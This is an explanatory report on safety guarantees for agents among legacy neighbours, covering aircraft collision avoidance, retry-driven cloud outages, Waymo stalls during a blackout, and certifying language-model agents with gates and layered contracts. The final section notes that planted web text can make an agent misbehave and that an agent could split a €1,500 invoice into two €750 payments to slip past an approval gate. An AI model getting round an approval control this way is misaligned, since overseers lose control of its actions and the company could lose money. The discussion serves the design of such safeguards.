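With 25 seconds' warning, one aircraft can make enough room by itself. The contract helps mainly by preventing both aircraft from dodging in the same direction. Usually only one of them receives a resolution advisory. In about 9 million flight hours over the busiest part of Europe, EUROCONTROL counted 1,072 encounters with at least one advisory, and both aircraft received one in only 170 of those encounters.

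### Neighbours without the equipment

TCAS II can also issue resolution advisories against an aircraft that does not carry it, if that aircraft's transponder reports its altitude. The risk reductions below come from simulations that Katz and colleagues cite.

| The other aircraft | What TCAS II provides | Reduction in collision risk |
|---|---|---|
| Has TCAS II, and both crews respond | Resolution advisories in opposite directions | By a factor of about 62 |
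| Reports its altitude but has no TCAS II | Resolution advisories for one aircraft only | By a factor of about 8 |
| Has a transponder that does not report altitude | Traffic advisories only, and only below 15,500 feet | No estimate |
| Has no working transponder | Nothing | None |

An aircraft without TCAS II does not coordinate its manoeuvres with an aircraft that has it, so its pilot may climb just as the other aircraft does. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, acknowledges in its booklet on TCAS II that protection depends on the other aircraft not manoeuvring in a way that defeats the advisory. It also expects TCAS II to cause some near collisions that would not happen otherwise, although the total number of near collisions is less than a tenth of what it would be without the system. EUROCONTROL gives a more cautious figure for a single aircraft, saying that fitting TCAS II cuts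 its collision risk by a factor of more than three, whatever equipment other aircraft carry.

### Pilots who do not comply

An aircraft can carry TCAS II and still not take part. In the European data, the system was out of service on about 1.4% of flights, and on another 0.6% it was in a mode that issues only traffic advisories. When a resolution advisory appeared, pilots were following it correctly eight seconds later in only 55% of cases. In the rest, they responded too weakly, too strongly, in the wrong direction or not at all.

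If two pilots responded independently, both would comply correctly in only about 30% of coordinated encounters. This figure probably overstates the danger, because excessive responses count as failures and few of the encounters were close. The aircraft passed within 400 feet vertically and 0.4 nautical miles horizontally in only 1.1% of them.

A pilot who disregards an advisory can be more dangerous than one who never received it. The other aircraft has received a message ruling out one vertical direction, so it moves in the other. If the first pilot manoeuvres against the advisory, both aircraft move in the same direction, and the vertical distance between them may not grow.

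This happened on 1 July 2002, when a Tupolev TU154M and a Boeing 757-200 collided at about 34,900 feet over Überlingen in southern Germany. The Tupolev was carrying passengers from Moscow to Barcelona and the Boeing was carrying cargo from Bergamo to Brussels, according to FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*. The official German inquiry, BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), records that all 71 people on board the two aircraft died.

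The advisories were correctly coordinated, with the Boeing's crew advised to descend and the Tupolev's crew to climb. The Boeing's crew followed theirs, but a controller had told the Tupolev's crew to descend, and they continued to do so. On the cockpit recording, one of them says, "It says 'climb'", and another replies that the controller "is guiding us down". Eight seconds before the collision, TCAS II issued an advisory to climb faster. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the inquiry faulted both the Tupolev's crew and air traffic control.

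The inquiry, quoted in MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, concluded that the aircraft would not have collided if both crews had obeyed TCAS II. The coordination worked, but the assumption that both crews would obey it was false. The rules were partly to blame, because the TCAS pilot's guide described the system as a back-up to air traffic control, and a crew could reasonably take that to mean that the controller's instructions took priority.

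In November 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization ruled that a resolution advisory from TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, takes precedence over a controller's instruction. Crews therefore comply with advisories more often. BFU, the German accident investigator, had argued that TCAS makes sense only if crews worldwide comply with it. Engineers also made the system less dependent on compliance. Version 7.1 of TCAS II, whose standard dates from 2008, can reverse an advisory in more of the cases where both aircraft are climbing or both are descending. Flight Safety Foundation explains that this helps when a pilot flies against an advisory or when an aircraft without TCAS II happens to thwart one. A reversal leaves less time, so pilots must start to respond within two and a half seconds, rather than the five allowed for an initial advisory.

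### Advisories from a probabilistic model

TCAS II projects a single future path for the other aircraft. Its successor, ACAS X, considers many possible paths and weights them by probability. For climb and descend advisories, it describes an encounter by five quantities: the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft are too close horizontally. For each such state $x$ and each possible advisory $u$, a computer calculates an expected cost in advance:

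$$J(x,u) = c(x,u) + \sum_{x'} P(x'\mid x,u)\,\min_{u'} J(x',u').$$

The immediate cost $c$ is very high for a collision and much lower for issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory. $P(x'\mid x,u)$ is the probability that the encounter moves to state $x'$ next. The calculation starts from the moment of a possible collision and works backwards, filling a large table with the results. In flight, ACAS X looks up the costs, averages them over the states consistent with its imperfect sensor readings, and issues the advisory with the lowest cost.

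$P$ contains the assumptions about people. It assumes that the other aircraft accelerates at random, following a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, and that the pilot's response delay follows a geometric distribution, so a pilot who has not yet responded has the same chance of doing so in each second. If that chance were one in five, the average delay would be five seconds, but about a tenth of pilots would take more than ten. ACAS X can therefore allow for slow pilots when it chooses an advisory. But a Gaussian badly underestimated rare manoeuvres by car drivers, and a pilot who descends on a controller's instructions is not accelerating at random.

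In Katz and colleagues' simplified example, the resulting policy issues no advisory when the other aircraft is level, at nearly the same altitude and still some way off, because it is best to wait until it becomes clearer which aircraft will be higher. It also issues none when a collision is so close that neither climbing nor descending could prevent it.

ACAS X uses the same coordination messages as TCAS II, so existing TCAS II units need no changes. When a message rules out a direction, ACAS X adds a large penalty to every advisory in that direction. The two systems will share the airspace for years, and EU regulation accepts either TCAS II version 7.1 or ACAS Xa, the variant for large aircraft.

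European simulations suggest that ACAS Xa, the newer aircraft collision avoidance system, improves most on TCAS II when a pilot does not comply. According to EUROCONTROL, it was 16–24% safer than TCAS II when pilots followed their advisories and about 47% safer when one pilot did not. It also issued about 60% fewer resolution advisories, which may help pilots trust the rest. TCAS II did slightly better between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft had a collision avoidance system.

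### A risk ratio and a proof

Regulators usually express the benefit of such a system as a risk ratio:

$$\text{risk ratio} = \frac{\text{collision risk with the system}}{\text{collision risk without it}}.$$

The ratio would be 0% for a system that prevented every collision and 100% for one that had no effect. It also counts collisions that the system causes, for example by sending an aircraft into the path of a third one that it has not detected. The European study found a ratio of 4.9% for TCAS II version 7.1. The ratio for ACAS Xa was 4.2%, or 3.7% if the other aircraft broadcast their positions. These figures cover only the logic that selects advisories, not faults in tracking.

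Real collisions are too rare to distinguish a ratio of 4.9% from one of 3.7% using the accident record. Katz and colleagues put the rate for jet airliners at about one per 650 million flight hours, or one every eight or nine years at a little over 75 million flight hours a year. Engineers instead simulate encounters using statistical models of recorded radar tracks. The ratio is an average over those encounters, so it can be excellent even if the system fails every time in some unusual geometry.

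A proof can cover the unusual geometries. Jeannin, Platzer and colleagues produced one for ACAS X, using the theorem prover KeYmaera X. For each advisory, they worked out a region of states in which following it prevents a collision. Checking the table directly was not feasible, because it gives rise to at least half a trillion cases, according to *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021).

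*Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) describes the geometry. Each encounter takes place in a vertical plane, and a zone shaped like a hockey puck, with radius $r_p$ and half-height $h_p$, marks how close the aircraft may come. For an aircraft approaching at a steady closing speed $u$, an advisory is safe if, at every future time $t$,

$$|r - ut| > r_p \quad\text{or}\quad |h - y(t)| > h_p.$$

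Here $r$ is the horizontal distance at the start, $h$ the other aircraft's relative altitude and $y(t)$ the height the pilot gains relative to it. In the head-on example, with the other aircraft level and the near-collision limits of 500 and 100 feet, the climb takes 10.6 seconds to provide enough separation. At a closing speed of 500 knots, the advisory must come while the aircraft are at least 9,400 feet apart. If the pilot takes ten seconds to respond instead of five, this minimum distance rises to about 13,600 feet.

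*Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) restates the theorem. Under assumptions that include the pilot's reaction time, the aircraft never collide if the encounter starts in the safe region of the current advisory and the system switches only to advisories that are safe at the moment of the switch.

When Jeannin and colleagues compared their regions with a version of the ACAS X table, they found states where the table's advisory conflicted with the theorem. The basic theorem requires an advisory to be safe without any later correction, but ACAS X can strengthen or reverse its advisory a few seconds later, so these counterexamples do not mean that a collision is likely. Each one still gives engineers a specific encounter to examine, which an average over millions of simulations could hide.

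The original proof took hundreds of hours of human work, while the 2022 method derives an explicit formula for the safe region automatically. The 2021 work treats an encounter as a game in which the two pilots decide independently, which is closer to real flying than assuming the other aircraft follows a fixed path. But a theorem that assumes the pilot follows the advisory does not apply to the Tupolev at Überlingen, whose crew did not follow theirs. A risk ratio can include such pilots, but only as often as the simulation's designers expect them.

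### Where the advisories stop

TCAS II issues no resolution advisories below about 1,000 feet above the ground, because a sudden manoeuvre there could distract the crew or send the aircraft into terrain. Neither kind of evidence shows that aircraft are protected below that height.

On 29 January 2025, an airliner about to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport collided with an Army helicopter at about 278 feet above sea level. All 67 people aboard both aircraft died. The NTSB's official investigation report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), found that the airliner's TCAS II worked as designed. It issued a traffic advisory, but the airliner was too low for a resolution advisory. The crew noticed the helicopter about one second before impact.

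The helicopter had no collision avoidance system. Its crew had told the controller that they could see the airliner and would keep clear of it, but they had not positively identified it among the lights of several aircraft. They did not receive the controller's instruction to pass behind the airliner, because one of the pilots pressed a transmit button for 0.8 seconds while the controller was speaking.

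The helicopter was also not broadcasting its position through ADS-B, a system in which aircraft transmit their satellite-derived position about once a second, because its transponder had the wrong settings. The NTSB concluded that a working broadcast would not have given the airliner's crew or the controller better information about the helicopter. The airliner had no equipment to receive it. The helicopter's crew had tablets that could have warned them of the airliner 48 seconds before the collision, but Army pilots rarely looked at the tablets on these low-level routes, and the sound did not reach their helmets.

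NTSB simulated the accident with newer equipment in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (2026). With ACAS Xa and a lower altitude limit, the airliner's crew would have received a resolution advisory, and the risk of a collision would have fallen by more than 90%. Giving the helicopter ACAS Xr, a variant still under development for helicopters, while leaving the airliner's limit unchanged cut the risk of a near collision by more than 50%. These percentages apply to the circumstances of this accident, not to the airspace as a whole. Lower limits would also bring more manoeuvres close to the ground, a danger regulators would need to weigh.

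The NTSB attributed the collision mainly to the FAA's decisions rather than to cockpit equipment. The FAA had placed a helicopter route very close to a runway's approach path and relied too heavily on pilots to see and avoid each other. In March 2025, the FAA removed that stretch of the route from its charts. Separating the routes can protect an airliner even from a helicopter with no working transponder, but only if the helicopter's pilots stay within the charted limits. On the night of the collision, the Army crew were flying above their route's maximum altitude.

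## How do failures spread when the neighbours are legacy software or infrastructure?

Programs on a network pass work to one another. An online shop's program requests a customer's details from an account service, the account service queries a database, and each waits for a reply. Other teams or companies run most of these services, so for any one agent they are legacy actors. A program's gain is the number of calls it sends on divided by the number it receives. The gains multiply along a chain of programs, as they do along a line of cars.

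### How one request becomes 27

A program that gets no reply cannot tell whether the other side is slow or has failed. It therefore has a timeout, a limit on how long it waits before it treats the call as failed. Many failures last only a moment, so the program then usually retries by sending the same request again.

The cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS) supplies kits of ready-made code for calling its services. According to AWS's *Retries*, one of these kits retries a failed call up to twice by default. An AI agent built on such a kit retries calls even if its designers never wrote a rule for it.

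Suppose a phone app calls a web server, which calls an account service, which calls a database, and each of the three callers tries up to three times. If the database stops answering, the account service calls it three times and then reports a failure to the web server. The web server tries the account service twice more, which brings the total to nine database calls. The app then tries the web server twice more, which brings the total to 27 for one tap on a screen. With five callers in the chain, the total would be 243, according to Nextpoint's summary of Amazon's engineering advice.

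The gain depends on how badly the database is doing. The calls continue until one succeeds or all 27 have failed, so if each fails independently with probability $p$, the average number is

$$1 + p + p^2 + \dots + p^{26} = \frac{1-p^{27}}{1-p}.$$

The gain is 1.01 when 1% of calls fail, 2 when half fail, 9.4 when 90% fail and 27 when all fail. A gentle test on an open road can reveal that a cruise controller amplifies disturbances, but a test of this software on a normal day would miss the amplification because the gain would be almost exactly 1.

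### An overload that outlasts its cause

For example, a service might be able to handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receive 700. Callers wait two seconds for a reply and make up to three attempts. The service queues requests and answers them in order.

A surge now brings 1,500 new requests a second, so the queue grows by 500 a second. If the surge ends after three seconds, 1,500 requests are waiting. The last of them gets its answer after 1.5 seconds, nobody retries, and the spare capacity of 300 a second clears the queue in five seconds.

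If the surge lasts ten seconds, the queue passes 2,000 requests after the first four. Every later request waits more than two seconds, so its caller gives up and sends another copy before the answer arrives. When the surge ends, the 700 new requests a second still produce up to 2,100 calls a second. The queue keeps growing by up to 1,100 a second, and the service spends all its capacity on requests whose callers have already given up.

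Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues named this pattern in *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (2021). A metastable failure is an overload that sustains itself after its trigger has gone. Here the trigger is the surge, and the retries sustain the overload. The overload could not last without the wasted work. If the service rejected surplus requests at once and spent no time on abandoned ones, it would give 1,000 useful answers a second, and the 700 callers a second would soon all be served.

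Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, proved a simple condition under which a service always recovers once the trigger has gone. Let $C$ be its normal capacity and $w$ the largest factor by which feedback can multiply the load. (If feedback also reduces capacity, $w$ includes that factor.) The normal load must stay below

$$L_{\text{stable}} = \frac{C}{w}.$$

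In the example, the highest safe load is 1,000/3, or about 333 requests a second. Behind three layers of retries, where $w$ is 27, it would be about 37. If callers retry without limit, no load is safe.

The same threshold applies to recovery. Once the service is stuck, returning demand to its normal 700 does not help. The operator has to turn away more than half of the normal traffic until the queue clears.

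This worst-case guarantee depends on spare capacity. It requires two-thirds of the service's capacity to be idle, but at 700 requests a second only 30% is. Operators knowingly accept the risk because spare capacity costs money. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can handle 300 requests a second. Adding a cache, a fast store of recent answers that handles 90% of requests, lets the system serve 3,000 a second. If the cache fails at that load, the database receives ten times what it can handle.

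### How often this happens

Huang and colleagues studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. One was at Twitter, where some of the researchers worked. The other 21 came from a search of more than 600 public incident reports, according to slides by Huang (2022). At least 4 of the 15 major AWS outages in the preceding decade were metastable. Retries sustained more than half of the failures in the public reports, and engineers' errors, such as faulty configurations, triggered about 45% of them. The failures most commonly lasted 4 to 10 hours, and one outage at IBM lasted more than three days.

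These counts are rough because companies publish reports mainly on severe outages, and some reports were too vague for the researchers to be sure a feedback loop was involved. The counts show that the pattern recurs across the industry, but not what share of all failures it causes.

The Twitter case involved a different loop, which began when queues grew and filled the computers' memory during a load test on a busy day. The software then spent more time clearing out unused data, which slowed the real work and lengthened the queues. Engineers had to shed load several times before the success rate stopped falling. An agent that never retries can therefore still get stuck in such a loop.

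Brooker (2021) praised the original paper but thought it overstated its novelty, since people in control engineering, health care and operations research already knew of such problems. These failures have been harder to predict than to explain. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated service that could handle 10 requests a second and normally received 5. Callers waited five seconds and retried up to five times. The load then rose to 15 requests a second for ten minutes.

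The service recovered when its queue had room for 35 requests but never did with room for 150, because a full queue of 150 takes 15 seconds to work through, three times as long as callers wait. A full queue of 35 takes 3.5 seconds. With the shorter queue, the service turns more requests away at the peak but answers the ones it accepts in time. Isaacs and colleagues reproduced the failure on Amazon's infrastructure, though the share of retries was 20% higher than in the simulation. They warn that such predictions have little practical value until a stress test on the real system confirms them.

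Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, trace the problem to loops in which each component disturbs the next by restoring its own stability. A caller retries to get its answer, which floods the server, and the server answers old copies of requests, which delays new ones. In their model, the server recovers if it handles first attempts before retries. They also redesigned the software that manages servers for a large gaming platform, where the failure had appeared as swings in the number of active servers. They proved that the new version returns to a stable state after any shock in a stated set. The proof has the same conditional form as the guarantees for cars, and it required control of the components in the loop, which an agent among legacy services does not have.

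### The cloud outage of October 2025

Late on 19 October 2025, a fault in a naming system started an outage in AWS's Northern Virginia region that continued into the next afternoon. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) gives the sequence of events in Pacific time.

DynamoDB is a database that AWS's customers and many of its own services use. Programs find it through DNS, which turns a name into the numerical addresses of machines. A program called the DNS Planner regularly makes a new plan of which addresses to list. Three copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, apply the plans independently, so that updates continue if one copy fails. Before an Enactor starts applying a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied.

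That night one Enactor ran unusually slowly. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor applied one of them and began to delete old ones. At that moment the slow Enactor, relying on a check it had made long before and that was now out of date, overwrote DynamoDB's main record with its old plan. The clean-up then deleted this old plan, which removed every address from the record. From 11:48 PM, programs that looked up DynamoDB found no address. The deletion also left the automation unable to apply any further plan, so engineers had to repair the record by hand, which they finished doing at 2:25 AM.

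By then the fault had spread to EC2, the service that rents out virtual machines. EC2's management software holds a lease on each physical server and renews it every few minutes with a check that depends on DynamoDB. The checks failed, and the leases gradually expired over two and a half hours. Virtual machines already running carried on, but EC2 could not start new ones on a server without a lease.

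At 2:25 AM the trigger was gone, and the software began to renew the leases. There were so many leases that attempts timed out before finishing, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls this state "congestive collapse", and it closely fits the definition of a metastable failure. The engineers had no established procedure for it. At 4:14 AM they limited incoming work and began restarting some of the management computers, which emptied the queues. All the leases were back by 5:28 AM.

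The recovery then overloaded other systems. A backlog of network settings had built up, so some new virtual machines started without a working connection. Load balancers, which spread traffic over many machines, put these machines into service too early. Health checks alternated between failing and passing, and healthy equipment dropped in and out of use. The extra work slowed the checking system, which triggered an automatic fallback that took more capacity out of service. Engineers switched off the fallback at 9:36 AM so all healthy machines could return.

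The outage ended at 2:20 PM, after fourteen and a half hours. The empty record accounts for less than a fifth of that time. Outside Amazon, the messaging service Signal was down for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025).

AWS switched off the Planner and Enactor worldwide until it could fix the fault. It also announced a limit on how much capacity a load balancer may remove, throttling that tightens as a queue grows, and tests of how the lease software recovers. These changes address the later stages of the outage as well as its trigger, which matters because the next trigger will probably be different. Huang and colleagues also count an earlier severe DynamoDB outage, in the same region in September 2015, as metastable.

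### Driverless cars at dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut off power to almost a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. In some cases a car also requests confirmation from a remote assistant before proceeding, and waits at the junction for the answer. This is a sensible fallback for a single car, since a junction without working signals is more dangerous than usual and the answer normally comes quickly.

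Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to California's regulator that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 PM. They had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 PM, the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level, answers slowed, and some cars stood still at dark junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 PM. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

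The filing reports 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. In over 96% of them the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest people had to retrieve it. The total includes cars held up by traffic and other causes, so not all of the stops were at dark signals.

The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo had about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. Waymo has not published how often its cars ask for help, but invented figures show why such a team can seem large enough. Suppose each of 829 cars needs help 1% of the time, independently of the others. About 8 cars then need help at a typical moment, and hardly ever more than 20. But if a power cut makes one car in ten ask for help, 83 requests arrive at once. The cars run the same software and respond to the same event, so their requests are correlated and the calculation for normal days fails.

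The stopped cars also burdened the city. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 PM and midnight, compared with 6 on the previous Saturday. One stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others got in the way of crews at two fires. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline and spent most of the call time on hold, including much of one 53-minute call. They were already handling about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day. The agency cautions that its records cannot separate the effect of the cars from that of the power cut, and that busy staff probably left many incidents unrecorded.

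Some robotaxis also blocked other robotaxis. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law, points out that someone may have to free certain cars before others, which is difficult when the software and remote staff treat each car separately. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also affected mobile networks, but Waymo attributes the delays to the number of requests.

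The overload outlasted the demand for rides. Most of the city's reports came between 6 and 8 PM, after Waymo had suspended the service. This was not strictly a metastable failure, though, because the traffic lights were still dark while the cars were stuck.

The safety researcher Philip Koopman called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software, according to Fortune (2025). That is fair as far as the individual cars are concerned, but the rule that made them wait was part of the system's design. Waymo had introduced it early on, when its fleet was smaller.

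Waymo now gets an alert when requests about dark traffic signals rise suddenly. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which lets cars there cross dark junctions without sending a request, a company director explained in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). This reduces the assistants' workload but removes the human check on each crossing. At a hearing in March, Waymo would not disclose how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many cars each assistant covers, according to SFCTA, the county's transport authority. Outsiders therefore cannot judge how large a surge in requests the service could handle today.

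The new tools deal with one common cause, but others remain. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymos became stranded in traffic after a fireworks display, and some ran out of power, according to ABC7 News' *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that in November several cars stopped on flooded streets and caused traffic jams. Waymo had tracked that storm and reduced its fleet in advance, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service* (2026). Reducing the fleet limits how many cars can get into trouble at once, whatever the cause.

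Cautious fallbacks can also block each other even when they share no staff. *COSAFE* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes two automated cars on conflicting paths at a junction without signals. A separate safety system takes over each car and prevents a crash, but then each car waits for the other indefinitely. The paper's remedy is a roadside computer that monitors the whole junction and assigns one car to go first. In simulation, this reduced safety violations by about 88%. The computer can direct only cars equipped to receive its instructions, so it cannot control human drivers.

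### Defences that work for one agent alone

Software engineers have several standard defences against overload. An agent can adopt any of them unilaterally, but the benefit depends on its position in the network.

| Defence | How it works | If only the agent adopts it |
|---|---|---|
| Retry budget | Retries may not exceed a set share of calls, such as 10% | The agent's own gain stays at or below 1.1, but other callers can still overload the service |
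| Backoff with jitter | The caller waits longer before each retry and varies the wait at random | The agent's retries are spread out, but in a long outage their number stays the same |
| Circuit breaker | After repeated failures, the caller stops calling and tests the service occasionally | The agent adds almost no load and can turn to a fallback, but other callers continue |
| Load shedding | A service rejects work that it cannot finish in time | The agent's own service keeps working, however often its callers retry |

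In the earlier example, a 10% retry budget for every caller would raise the stable load from 333 to 909 requests a second, above the normal 700. If only some callers adopt the budget, the others still make up to three attempts per request, and the service is safe only if callers with a budget account for at least 83% of normal traffic. One automated car on a road may offset several human drivers because the disturbance has to pass through it, but callers send requests to a shared service in parallel, so a retry budget on one caller does not reduce the calls from the rest.

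An agent in the middle of a chain has more influence over the number of calls. If the account service in the first example stopped retrying, the database would receive at most 9 calls instead of 27, even if the app and the web server kept retrying. AWS's *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* (2022) recommends that services low in a chain retry at most once and leave further retries to the layers above.

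Load shedding is the strongest defence for an agent that provides a service, because it needs no cooperation from callers. It works only if rejecting a request takes much less effort than answering it. The agent must also reject requests before their callers give up waiting.

Backoff helps less than its popularity suggests. If every request gets three attempts and all of them fail, 700 new requests a second produce 2,100 calls a second in the long run, whether the retries come after one second or ten. The delay helps in a short disturbance, when the service may recover before the retries arrive. Backoff removed the failure in the model of Farahbakhsh and colleagues, but callers in that model retried forever, so lengthening the waits greatly reduced the number of retries. Random variation in the delay, called jitter, prevents thousands of callers that failed together from retrying at the same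 moment.

A circuit breaker reduces the agent's load the most, but Brooker, an engineer at Amazon, objects that it switches the system between two modes and the rarely used one is hard to test, according to Nextpoint's summary. Amazon prefers a retry budget, which works the same way at all times. In the current AWS SDKs, the default mode combines a retry quota with backoff and jitter, according to AWS's *Retry behavior*. Another mode can also delay first attempts, which limits the load even without retries.

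Callers have little incentive to limit their retries when a service is overloaded. If each attempt has an even chance of failing, a caller that tries once succeeds half the time, and one that tries up to three times succeeds in seven cases out of eight. An agent that retries less to spare the service gets worse results for its own users. The service can remove the advantage of retrying by giving each caller a fixed share of its capacity, or by answering first attempts before retries.

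### Where the comparison with traffic fails

A car in a single lane follows one other car, but a service may have thousands of callers and depend on dozens of other services. Disturbances can reach it by several routes and return to where they began. The gains multiply again on every pass around such a loop, as they do on a circular track. A designer can break the loop by lowering the gain at one point, but only if they know the loop exists. Isaacs and colleagues had simulated at most three dependent services at a time, far fewer than the October outage affected.

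Engineers can also fix software failures in ways that have no equivalent on roads. San Francisco had to clear its streets one car at a time, but engineers can discard a queue of requests, restart a computer and let callers try again, as AWS did with its lease software.

The most serious difference is that a guarantee has to cover a wider range of behaviours from legacy software than from cars. A following car can prepare for the hardest braking that tyres allow, but an old service may answer at once, after an hour, twice or never, and nothing physical limits how quickly its failures multiply. An agent's designers can impose some limits themselves. A timeout treats every late answer as a failure, a bounded queue caps the waiting time, and a rate limit caps what any caller can send.

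Such limits do not reveal whether an answer is correct. During the October outage, the AWS support website moved to another region as designed. It had a fallback in case the account information system failed to respond. That system responded with invalid data instead, so the fallback never started and the website locked out legitimate customers for almost three hours.

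## What can be certified for AI agents in open deployments?

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses each step and ordinary software carries it out, such as by opening a web page, editing a file or querying a company's database. Its neighbours are websites, old servers, the people who write to it and sometimes other agents. A web page can contain any text, including text someone planted to make the agent misbehave. Designers can still certify some things about such an agent, but how much they must assume about its neighbours depends on whether the guarantee covers the agent's own actions, the systems it touches or harm to people.

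### Actions, system states and harm

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers' invoices, and the designers want to guarantee that it never sends a payment above €1,000 without a manager's approval. They put a small conventional program, a gate, between the language model and the payment system. The gate blocks any payment above the limit that lacks approval. The proof concerns only the gate, so it holds however unpredictable the model is. It assumes that every payment passes through the gate and that nobody can forge an approval. It also covers only the rule as written, so the agent could still split a €1,500 bill into two payments of €750 and send both without approval.

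A promise that each invoice is paid exactly once is harder to certify, because it concerns the state of the payment server. When the server reports a failure, it may have made the payment anyway, so retrying could pay the invoice twice and not retrying could leave it unpaid. The agent can attach a unique number to each payment to identify repeats, but this works only if the server checks the number.

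Harm also depends on facts beyond the agent's actions and the server's records. For example, a criminal may send a flawless invoice with his own bank details on it. The agent then takes only permitted actions and the server records exactly one payment, but the money goes to the criminal.

| Target | Example | What it depends on besides the agent |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own actions | No payment above €1,000 without approval | Nothing, if the gate is the only route and approvals are genuine |
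| The state of connected systems | Each invoice is paid exactly once | How the payment server treats repeats and reports failures |
| Harm in the world | Nobody loses money to a false invoice | Suppliers, criminals, bank staff |

The best published results concern the agent's own actions. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, review several gates on those actions. One, Agent-C, translates rules about the order of actions into logic and uses an automatic solver to enforce them. It enforced its rules perfectly on retail and airline benchmark tasks. Another, AgentSpec, prevented unsafe actions in over 90% of cases with agents that write code.

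Agents without such gates have done much worse. On a benchmark from December 2024, none of 16 popular agents scored above 60% for safety. They averaged 68.4% on what they wrote but only 30.4% on what they did. Newer agents may score higher.

### A chain of three contracts

Bensalem and colleagues propose to certify an agent through three assume-guarantee contracts, each pairing an assumption with a promise. Their example is a robot in a care home. A caregiver tells it to visit three rooms before 15:00, check that the residents are well and have had enough to drink, bring water if needed, and avoid disturbing anyone's rest. A language model turns these instructions into a plan, which must pass three layers of checks.

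| Layer | When it checks | What it assumes | What it promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Before the robot observes its surroundings | An authorised person made the request | The plan visits only permitted rooms, includes the water step and breaks no policy |
| Operational | Once sensors have reported the current conditions | The user layer's promise | The robot acts only in conditions for which it is certified |
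| Functional | Continuously, as the robot moves | The operational layer's promise | No collisions, and no more force than the limit allows |

The user layer would reject a plan that takes the robot through a bathroom with its cameras on. The operational layer would cancel a visit to a room during a clinical procedure and lower the speed limit in a badly lit corridor. The functional layer stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor, using control barrier functions, the same method used to protect the gaps between cars. If rearranged furniture blocks the way, it reports this to the layers above and the agent makes a new plan.

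The contracts form a chain in which each layer guarantees what the next layer assumes. Even so, the guarantee of no collisions still depends partly on the residents, since a person can walk into a robot that is standing still.

Bensalem and colleagues argue that an agent needs at least three separately certified stages, because the necessary facts become available at different times. An engineer can check the caregiver's authority in advance, the lighting only on the day, and contact with a resident only while the robot is moving. Similarly, the server's response to the invoice agent can be checked only after the agent has sent the payment.

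This point about timing is sound, but the claim that no other design will work is partly a matter of definition. Bensalem and colleagues would count a single program that made all three checks in sequence as a three-layer design with hidden boundaries. They also dismiss advance certification of movement under worst-case assumptions as too conservative to be practical, but the safe following distance for cars relies on such assumptions about braking and still leaves roads usable.

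### How the failure probabilities add up

Suppose each layer breaks its promise in at most 1% of the tasks in which its assumption holds. If anything goes wrong in a task, one of the layers must have failed first. The layers before it kept their promises, so its own assumption was true and its chance of failing was at most 1%. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances, a rule known as the union bound. Therefore

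$$P(\text{failure}) \le 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.03.$$

The layers need not fail independently for this to hold. If each rate is exactly 1%, the chain rule of probability gives the precise figure:

$$P(\text{safe}) = p_U \cdot p_{O|U} \cdot p_{F|OU} = 0.99^3 \approx 0.970.$$

Here $p_U$ is the probability that the user layer meets its guarantee, $p_{O|U}$ is the probability that the operational layer meets its guarantee given that the user layer has, and $p_{F|OU}$ is the probability that the functional layer meets its guarantee given that both others have.

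The three layers look for different errors, so all of them have to work, and their failure rates add up. Failure rates multiply only when independent filters look for the same error. Three such filters that each miss 1% of errors would together let through one in a million. If the layers rely on the same language model, they may fail on the same tasks. This would make backups less effective, but in this chain it means that fewer tasks go wrong in total than if each layer failed on different ones.

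The 3% bound also applies only to tasks that began with a valid request. If 5% of requests came from someone without authority, the bound would rise to 8%. If an attacker could pass off requests as genuine at will, there would be no guarantee.

If an agent relies on three layers and each fails on at most 1% of tasks, the agent fails on at most 3% of tasks. At 100 tasks a day, that still allows an average of three failures a day. If the 1% applies to each step instead of each task, the bound for a 50-step task is 150%, which rules out nothing. To keep the bound for such a task at 3%, each layer may fail on at most 0.02% of steps.

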